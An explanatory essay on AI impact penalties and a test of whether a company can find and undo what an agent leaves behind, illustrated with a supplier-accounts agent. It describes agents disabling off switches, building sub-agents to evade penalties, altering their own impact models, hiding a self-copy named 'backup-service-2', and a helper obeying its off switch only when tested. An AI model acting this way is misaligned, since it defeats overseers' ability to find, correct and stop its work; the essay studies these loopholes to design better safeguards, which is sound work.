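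They suggest separating the consequences of reaching the goal from the steps the agent took to get there, and letting the agent undo only the steps. The corrected balances are a consequence, and creating the token was a step. Making this distinction requires a causal map of the task, and they say extending the idea to tasks without a definite goal remains an open problem.

"Doing nothing" isn't always a safe baseline. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent then wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An accounting agent might face the same problem halfway through moving €600 from one supplier's entry to another, when stopping would leave the money in neither.

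### Learning which changes are irreversible

A program can try to learn from experience which changes tend not to reverse, instead of calculating reachability. Rahaman and colleagues let an agent act at random and record the states it passes through. They then train a function h to give each state a number that rises as much as possible, on average, from one state to the next. A further term keeps the numbers from growing without limit. In a room where a clumsy agent keeps breaking vases, states with more broken vases come later and get higher numbers.

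The irreversibility of a change from s to s′ is then

η(s → s′) = h(s′) − h(s)

and the agent's reward becomes r − λ × max(η, 0). If h works as intended, a change that happens equally often in both directions costs nothing, and breaking 100 vases costs about 100 times as much as breaking one. The agent needs neither a baseline nor a simulator.

The result depends on whose behaviour was recorded. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. A program trained only on recordings of a kintsugi workshop might learn that vases naturally become whole. Random behaviour avoids this problem, but it explores complicated environments poorly. Two states may also have the same number because the recordings contained no route between them, so a low η doesn't guarantee a way back.

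Random behaviour is a poor guide to what a company's staff can undo. An agent pressing buttons at random would often delete files but almost never restore a backup from another account, so the learned measure would rate the deletion as irreversible even if an administrator could undo it in ten minutes.

### What the agent can reach and what the principal can undo

All the reachability formulas above describe which states the agent could reach if it kept acting, whereas the revocability test concerns what the company could do if the agent stopped. The two definitions give different results for ordinary artifacts, as some variations on the accounting example show. Relative reachability here counts only permanent losses and assumes that the agent keeps running.

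| What the agent has done | Relative reachability | Revocability test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed 240 balances and kept the only copy of the old values in its own memory | No loss, because the agent can write them back | Fails |
| Installed a script under an account that nobody at the company checks | No loss, because the agent can delete it | Fails |
| Deleted a file whose only backup is in an account that the agent can't use | A loss, because the agent can't recover it | Passes if the company can find the deletion and restore the file |
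| Emailed a supplier | A loss, perhaps a very small part of the average | Fails |

In the third case, the agent scores worse because the company followed good practice and kept the backup out of its reach. In the first, the agent preserves the old balances only while it is running, so it can score well by staying switched on, and shutting it down would leave the company with no way to restore them. Yudkowsky's abortable plans avoid this problem by giving people an instruction that also deals with whatever the agent has made.

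Agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments sometimes kept themselves running. In one grid world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the round before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if their penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but not if it also counted gains. No agent with the starting state as its baseline disabled the switch. The researchers warn that penalising gains can also obstruct changes that people want, and they note that the result did not hold in a different off-switch world, where an interruption left the agent stuck without ending the round.

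One could rewrite relative reachability for the principal by letting R(x; s) be the company's chance of restoring state s with its own staff and permissions after the agent has stopped. This would correct the first and third rows of the table, but the hidden script would be no easier to find, because the formula assumes that whoever chooses the return plan knows the current state.

Moldovan and Abbeel's condition comes closer to including the search, because it requires a single return plan that works despite what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the company knows that the script is on one of 50 servers. Deleting the script would be easy if the company knew which server it was on. Since the company doesn't know, it needs one plan that works in every case, such as searching all 50 servers. The condition doesn't help if the company doesn't suspect that a script exists, because the calculation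 includes only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

The impact measures have another problem if the agent calculates its own score. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent in the real world must rely on an imperfect model of its surroundings, and that it would have an incentive to alter the model to make its actions appear to have little impact. Under the revocability test, the company does the checking and can compare the agent's account with independent logs.

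A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, as it does for the eggs in the omelette, so an agent would still send the export to an outsider if doing so were profitable enough. The outsider's copy fails the revocability test however profitable it was to send. But the test doesn't help in choosing between two actions that both fail, whereas relative reachability could at least show that one closes off four times as many states as the other.

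The test also gives the agent no reason for offsetting. The agent passes if it leaves the corrected balances in a form the company can undo, and it doesn't score higher by undoing them itself.

### The sub-agent problem

An agent with a penalty on its own abilities might build another agent without that penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how this could work in a grid world with two buttons. The agent gets its reward when any robot presses the blue button. The red button represents an ability that people don't want the agent to gain, and the agent starts eight steps away from it. The penalty, a simple form of attainable utility, applies whenever the agent could reach the red button faster than it could from its starting position.

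The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. To avoid the penalty, the agent has to take a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns. But parts for a second robot are lying beside it. If it assembles them, this sub-agent can take the short route in nine turns while the agent stays where it is, still eight steps from the red button. The agent comes out ahead as long as building the robot takes fewer than 19 turns. Suppose it takes five and each turn's delay reduces the reward by 5 per cent. The reward for pressing the blue button is then worth

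0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, compared with 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24 for the long corridor

The penalty stays at zero because the formula measures how quickly the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent can't command the sub-agent. If it could order the sub-agent to turn south, the red button would be a single turn away, and the penalty would apply. The agent therefore escapes the penalty by giving up control over what it has built. This works only if the sub-agent won't press the red button itself, since otherwise the agent could get the button pressed just by waiting.

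The stepwise baseline can be even easier to evade. The agent programs the sub-agent to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wanted done. From then on the agent does nothing, which is also the baseline, so the difference is always zero. Rollouts in which the agent does nothing make this harder, because the simulation includes the sub-agent's later actions. Armstrong regards the version with rollouts as equivalent to the inaction baseline from the moment the sub-agent exists.

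With the inaction baseline, sub-agents weaken penalties for losing abilities less than penalties for gaining them. In another version of the world, the agent can give the sub-agent legs only by giving up its own. It could then no longer reach the red button, and it would be penalized for that loss unless the sub-agent still obeyed it. Armstrong concludes that sub-agents undermine attainable utility, which was meant to limit an agent's power, much more than they undermine relative reachability. Naiff and Goel are less reassured about relative reachability, because an agent that gains power through a sub-agent may be able to do great damage while keeping every state reachable. They add that the agent might persuade a person to act for it instead of building a sub-agent.

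One commenter on the post observed that the penalty can't distinguish a sub-agent from a human. Removing the comparison with doing nothing would close the loophole, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends partly on his age, and expected a robust measure to need much more detail about its surroundings. Another commenter, who wrote the *Reframing Impact* series, disagreed, arguing that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. Those results don't settle the matter, because the loophole can appear only if an agent can build a sub-agent.

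Another objection was that the construction might be circular. The sub-agent is supposed to help or hinder depending on whether the agent is taking the best route to the red button, but the best route depends on what the sub-agent does. Armstrong answered that the sub-agent only needs a much simpler rule, which is to get out of the way when the agent starts moving towards the button.

A later redesign of attainable utility replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own main goal. A sub-agent that makes the agent better at its task then increases the quantity the penalty is based on, so the agent has less reason to use this trick. But once the sub-agent exists, the agent can still reduce the penalty to zero by doing nothing. Critics also objected that a penalty based only on the agent's own goal no longer protects the vase.

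Armstrong sees the sub-agent as one example of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In his grid world, an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without penalty, because it could no longer turn towards it.

In the accounting example, the helper agent is a sub-agent with a working token. Under attainable utility, the accounting agent's score could improve if it could no longer give the helper orders. The revocability test treats the helper as an artifact no matter who gives it orders, so the company has to be able to find it and stop it. A version of the trick could still deceive an inspector if the helper stopped whenever somebody tested its off switch but passed its token on when nobody was testing. The helper would then look revocable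 until the company searched for other holders of the token.

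## Deciding whether an artifact may stay

Once the company has listed what the agent left behind, somebody has to decide which items may stay. The decisions depend on what the test means by "undo". If it means restoring the exact earlier state, a delivered email fails even after the supplier has its money back and has accepted an apology. Under a looser definition the email may pass, but so may things the company has very little control over.

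### Four versions of the test

Every version below requires the company to be able to find the artifact. They differ in what else it must be able to do.

Under the strict version, the company must be able to restore the actual earlier state without losing other people's later work. This is the easiest version to check, because an inspector can compare a restored balance with the saved one without having to judge what a loss was worth. It also gives the company a good reason to have its agents write drafts, hold emails in a queue and save old values.

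The compensation version also accepts a further action that makes up for the effect, at a cost within a limit set beforehand. Businesses already handle many mistakes this way, through refunds and credit notes, and a hotel booking that costs €10 to cancel would fail the strict version. The difficulty is who decides whether the compensation is enough. *Can You Undo It?* allows a limited difference in its compensable class, R2, if the principal accepts it. That works when only the principal is affected. But if an email has left a supplier overdrawn, the company shouldn't be the one to decide whether it has paid enough, so the version used here requires the supplier to accept the compensation too.

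The approval version is the same as the strict one, except that an artifact the company can't undo may stay if a person approved the irreversible step beforehand. Some of the most useful steps an agent can take are irreversible, and a person's judgement helps most before the agent takes them.

The deadline version requires the company to complete a strict undo within a stated time of deciding on it. An artifact that expires by itself within that time also passes. With a limit of one hour, the condition is

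time to find + time to undo ≤ 1 hour

The case for a deadline is that a script or token can do more harm the longer it lasts. The strict version of the test would pass a script even if it took three weeks to trace and delete.

### Verdicts on the supplier accounts

The verdicts below assume that the company saved the old balances and that no payment run has used the new ones. Nobody approved the emails, the handover of the token or the upload of the file. The compensation limit is €10,000 for the whole job.

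| What the agent left | Strict | Compensation | Approval | One-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly script | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Token that the reporting service will accept for another 50 minutes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 228 rows that nobody has edited since | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12 rows that staff have edited since | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ten emails still in the queue | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
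| 16 delivered emails with no payment so far | Fail | Fail for now | Fail | Fail |
| Four delivered emails that led suppliers to pay | Fail | Pass if the suppliers accept the €6,035 | Fail | Fail |
| Exported file on the company's own storage | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exported file after the upload to the credit firm | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The job as a whole fails all four versions, because one failing item is enough.

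The token passes only the deadline version of the test, because it will expire within the hour but the company can't withdraw it before then. The company can restore the 12 edited rows properly, but a clerk needs an afternoon to do it, so the rows fail only the deadline version.

The compensation version gives an odd result for the delivered emails. The four that cost suppliers money can pass, because the company knows what it owes. The 16 that seem to have done no harm fail for now, because nobody knows the most they could cost until those suppliers reply.

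The approval version gives the same result as the strict one here only because nobody approved anything. If a manager had approved all 30 emails without noticing the wrong figures, the 20 delivered ones would pass the approval version.

### A newsletter that nobody can unsend

Suppose the agent also writes the company's December newsletter. A marketing manager approves the text and the mailing list, and the agent sends it to 5,000 subscribers. The newsletter fails the strict and deadline versions of the test because nobody can unsend it. It seems to fail the compensation version too, because there is no obvious way to compensate 5,000 people for a newsletter they asked for. Yet the company got what it wanted, so revocability can't be necessary for everything an agent leaves behind.

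A defender of the strict version can answer that the newsletter is acceptable but not supervised. The manager approved it but has no control over the 5,000 copies, so if a price is wrong, she can only send a correction. That description seems fair, but it gives up the half of the original rule under which a leftover is acceptable only if the company can undo it.

The approval version keeps both halves by letting approval replace the power to undo. The test is then only as good as the approval, which should cover a particular text, list and date. A manager who agreed in January to "regular newsletters" hasn't approved the one for December. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adds that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. An agent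 that decided for itself might class the newsletter as routine.

People also stop reading requests. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that come too often or are too complicated, much as internet users rarely read terms of service. A cautious approval policy can produce many requests. In the replay of recorded runs, only 119 of 770 successful runs without an attack would have finished without a request. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends regular audits of human oversight. The company could do this by occasionally including a test request that a careful manager ought to refuse.

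### A hidden copy that anyone could delete

The opposite objection is that an artifact can be revocable and still unacceptable. Suppose the agent starts a second copy of itself in the company's cloud account without asking and names it "backup-service-2". An administrator could find the copy in the control panel, trace it to the agent through the account's log, and delete it in a minute, but nobody has any reason to look.

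Finding an artifact includes learning that the agent put it there. The log shows this for the copy, so the copy passes the strict version of the test despite its disguise. Without that record, it would fail every version. The disguise is still a bad sign, because an agent that hid one copy badly may have hidden another well. The company can accept the verdict on this copy and still have less confidence in the rest of its list.

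A ban on unapproved replication would still forbid the copy. The revocability test can't replace that ban, because the copy may do harm before anyone deletes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that agents may start sub-agents that their operators don't always see. It recommends keeping a register of approved agents, periodically comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any not on it. The comparison would expose "backup-service-2", but not a copy that the agent had saved as a file and not yet started, or one on somebody else's server.

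### Harm that is over by the next day

An agent can also do serious harm through a change that somebody reverses a day later. Suppose that on Monday it wrongly marks a fruit supplier as suspended, and the warehouse turns away the supplier's lorry. An administrator lifts the suspension on Tuesday, which fully restores the database row, but by then the fruit has spoiled.

The test can handle this case because the spoiled fruit is also an effect of what the agent did. The company can't undo the spoilage, so the agent's work fails the strict version of the test. An inspector who looked only at the database would miss the spoilage.

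The test is harder to defend when an action leaves nothing behind. Suppose an agent that runs a care home's heating turns it off on a cold night. A nurse turns it back on in the morning, and all the residents recover. Nothing is left to find or undo, so the agent's action passes all four versions of the test, even though the residents spent the night shivering. A defender of the test has to reply that it covers what an agent leaves behind, and that the home needs other rules for what happens in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* takes much the same position, noting that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. It doesn't offer reversibility as a replacement for limits on severity or authority.

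### Should authorisation or severity decide instead?

Even if the company needs rules about authority and severity anyway, it has a reason to keep revocability too. People approve an action before they know whether it contains a mistake, and the power to undo is most useful when the approver was wrong. The argument for doing without revocability is that a signed approval is much easier to check than a list of artifacts.

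Severity of harm is a stronger candidate for the test than revocability. A thank-you email to a supplier is irreversible but harmless, whereas a change to the supplier's bank details is reversible but can send a large payment to a stranger that same night. The strict revocability test would reject the email and allow the change, while a test based on severity would probably do the opposite.

The trouble is that somebody has to predict the severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nightly script has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error that would cost €100 a day. If the company can find and remove a faulty script within three days, for €50, the expected loss is

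0.05 × (3 × 100 + 50) = €17.50

If the company can't find the script, and it runs for two years, the expected loss is

0.05 × (730 × 100) = €3,650

Now suppose the company has underestimated the daily harm, and the true figure is €1,000. The expected loss rises to €152.50 if it can remove the script and to €36,500 if it can't. Being able to remove the script limits the loss from a bad estimate. Revocability helps much less with an email whose harm is complete when the recipient reads it, so the company has to rely on its judgement of severity in that case.

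Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a different criterion, the number of actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. In its simplest form, an agent may take T actions in a row if experience shows that any sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. He argues that an agent's actions are easy to observe, while nobody can reliably observe the state of a complicated, open-ended environment. His argument is also an objection to the revocability test, which requires the company to know what has changed.

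The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to what it leaves behind. Sending one newsletter can leave 5,000 copies, while reading the ledger thousands of times may leave nothing. PocketOS lost access to its database through the deletion of one volume, although Osogami assumes that developers can easily identify and exclude harmful individual actions. A limit on unsupervised actions would still be useful alongside the revocability test, since a shorter run usually leaves fewer artifacts to trace.

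### When undoing costs too much

Suppose nobody saved the 240 old balances, but a clerk could work each one out from the suppliers' statements in 20 minutes. That would take 80 hours and, at €40 an hour, cost €3,200. If the wrong figures are likely to cost the company only €500, a sensible company will leave the rows in place because removing them isn't worth the money. Calling those rows supervised would be misleading.

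A company that wants to limit the cost of removing artifacts should set the limit before the job starts. Afterwards, whoever has to pay has a reason to call the bill too high. The limit should also apply to the whole job. With a limit of €100 per artifact, 100 artifacts that cost €50 each to remove would all pass, and removing them all would cost the company €5,000.

### When somebody else has to agree

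*Can You Undo It?* requires, for exact restoration, that the principal can act without another person's intervention. If the principal is a company, "another person" has to mean someone outside the company, since its own database administrator acts for it. If the principal is one employee using an agent for her own work, the administrator is another person, and may be unavailable. The inspector therefore has to establish who the principal is before judging any artifact.

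When undoing an action depends on an outsider, it matters whether the outsider agreed in advance. A credit firm that has promised nothing can refuse to delete the uploaded file. A hosting firm that lets customers cancel any deletion within 48 hours has already agreed, and the customer only has to press a button. The deletion therefore passes the strict version of the test for those 48 hours.

A contract that obliges the credit firm to delete data on request is a harder case. The company has a right to the deletion, but the firm still has to carry it out, and could break the contract. It seems reasonable to count the file as revocable only if the firm has shown in a trial that it can delete such files, including from its backups, and the contract prevents it from passing them on. (Agreements of this kind can also create the moral hazard that Chan and colleagues worry about.)

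### When nobody looks

A company may be able to find every artifact but never try. OpenAI could trace the access to the Medicare portal from its records of past agent runs, but took 54 days to do so. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company might fall behind because agents work faster than people can monitor them, their tools act outside the monitored system, or their logs are very long and repetitive.

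The delay matters because the power to undo can run out. Suppose the company keeps backups for 30 days, checks for artifacts every 90 days, and its agents leave artifacts at a steady rate. If each check finds everything, the share that it finds in time is

30 ÷ 90 = 1/3

The other two thirds were revocable for a month, but nobody knew about them then. An artifact should therefore count as findable only if the company's routine checks would find it while it can still be undone. In this example, the company would have to check at least every 30 days or keep its backups longer.

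### When other people come to depend on it

Suppose the company finds the nightly script that an agent left behind, sees that it is harmless and leaves it running. Three months later, the finance team uses the script's report to close the books each month, and the sales team has built a chart on it, though nobody decided that the company should rely on the script. An administrator can still delete the script in seconds, but doing so would now stop two teams from working.

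A pass can therefore go out of date even if the artifact hasn't changed. One remedy is to have every artifact expire after, say, 30 days unless a named person adopts it. That person would have to check what the script does and maintain it, as with any other software the company owns. The Australian Cyber Security Centre already recommends passwords and tokens that expire when a job is complete. Before a script expires, the company should also warn anyone who uses its report, or the expiry will cause the same trouble as a sudden deletion.

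### What a rehearsal can show

A developer who claims that people can undo an agent's work can test the claim by rehearsing a clean-up. *Can You Undo It?* argues that such claims should be possible to disprove. The paper's trials were useful partly because it reported failures, such as the one with Git's unfinished merge.

In a rehearsal, somebody who takes no part in the search plants artifacts of different kinds, such as files, scheduled scripts, tokens and changed rows. Other staff make ordinary edits afterwards, so that the clean-up has later work to preserve. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

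| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted artifacts found | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Longest time to withdraw access | 50 minutes |
| Planted artifacts fully undone | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Later edits lost | 2 of 60 |
| Residue | One empty database table and a supplier's copy of a test email |

The developer should report the longest time to withdraw access, because an average would hide the one service that kept accepting a token. The developer should also calculate the share of artifacts undone out of all 50, because leaving out the three that the searchers missed would raise it to 94 per cent.

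The planted artifacts also help to estimate how many real ones the searchers missed. If they found 188 real artifacts, and real artifacts are as easy to find as planted ones, the total is about

188 ÷ 0.94 = 200

so about 12 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if the agent hides things in places that the person planting them didn't think of.

Finding all 50 artifacts in a rehearsal doesn't prove that the company's list is complete. Searchers with a 94 per cent chance of finding each artifact, independently of the others, would still find all 50 about 4.5 per cent of the time (0.94⁵⁰). A larger rehearsal, or several, would give better evidence.

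The trials in *Can You Undo It?* did not cover simultaneous edits, crashes, expired backups or changed permissions, so a developer should include these in its rehearsals. Some rehearsals should come without warning, in case a sub-agent obeys its off switch only when it detects a test. Because the results depend on a company's backups and permissions, each company that uses the agent has to repeat the rehearsals.

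### What existing rules require

No law or guidance discussed here requires such a rehearsal before an agent's artifacts may stay. Several do require some power to reverse what an AI system has done. The best known, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, covers only high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that reconciles supplier accounts.

Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define how far a reversal has to go. A lender could reverse a refused loan by changing its own record, without making up for any harm the refusal had already caused the applicant. The article sets no time limit, and it requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so someone could argue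 that an expensive reversal isn't necessary. It concerns oversight while a system is in use, so it is unclear whether it covers a script that keeps running after the company has stopped using the agent.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains it. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

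On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. This guidance comes closer to the revocability test because it recommends "auditing and reversibility following task execution", but it doesn't specify who must be able to reverse the agent's work, how completely or how quickly. It also advises organisations to classify actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility", without explaining how to weigh the three against each other. Its advice on rollback is about returning a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which would repair the accounting agent but leave the 240 rows unchanged.

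Singapore's framework for agents, published in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), is closer to the approval version. IMDA, which wrote it, recommends human approval at important points such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions". An organisation following this advice has to decide for itself whether an email it can correct counts as irreversible.

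In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technical standards for Australian government bodies, published an addendum on agents. Its *Whole of AI lifecycle* section calls for human intervention in "irreversible or high-risk actions", again without defining them. The *Design* section lists "automatic rollbacks" among the fail-safes but doesn't specify what they should restore. The *Introduction* recommends shutdown and recovery mechanisms that return a system to "the last known safe state", but doesn't make clear whether that state includes the databases that the agent changed.

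The addendum's rules for shutting down an agent, in *Decommission*, come closest to a rule about artifacts. Agencies must ensure that all tools, logs and resources unique to each agent are "properly removed or repurposed". The addendum does not define "properly", and the duty applies when an agency retires an agent, which may be years after the task that left the artifact. Including the logs is risky, because an agency that deleted them first would lose its best means of checking that it had found everything else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.
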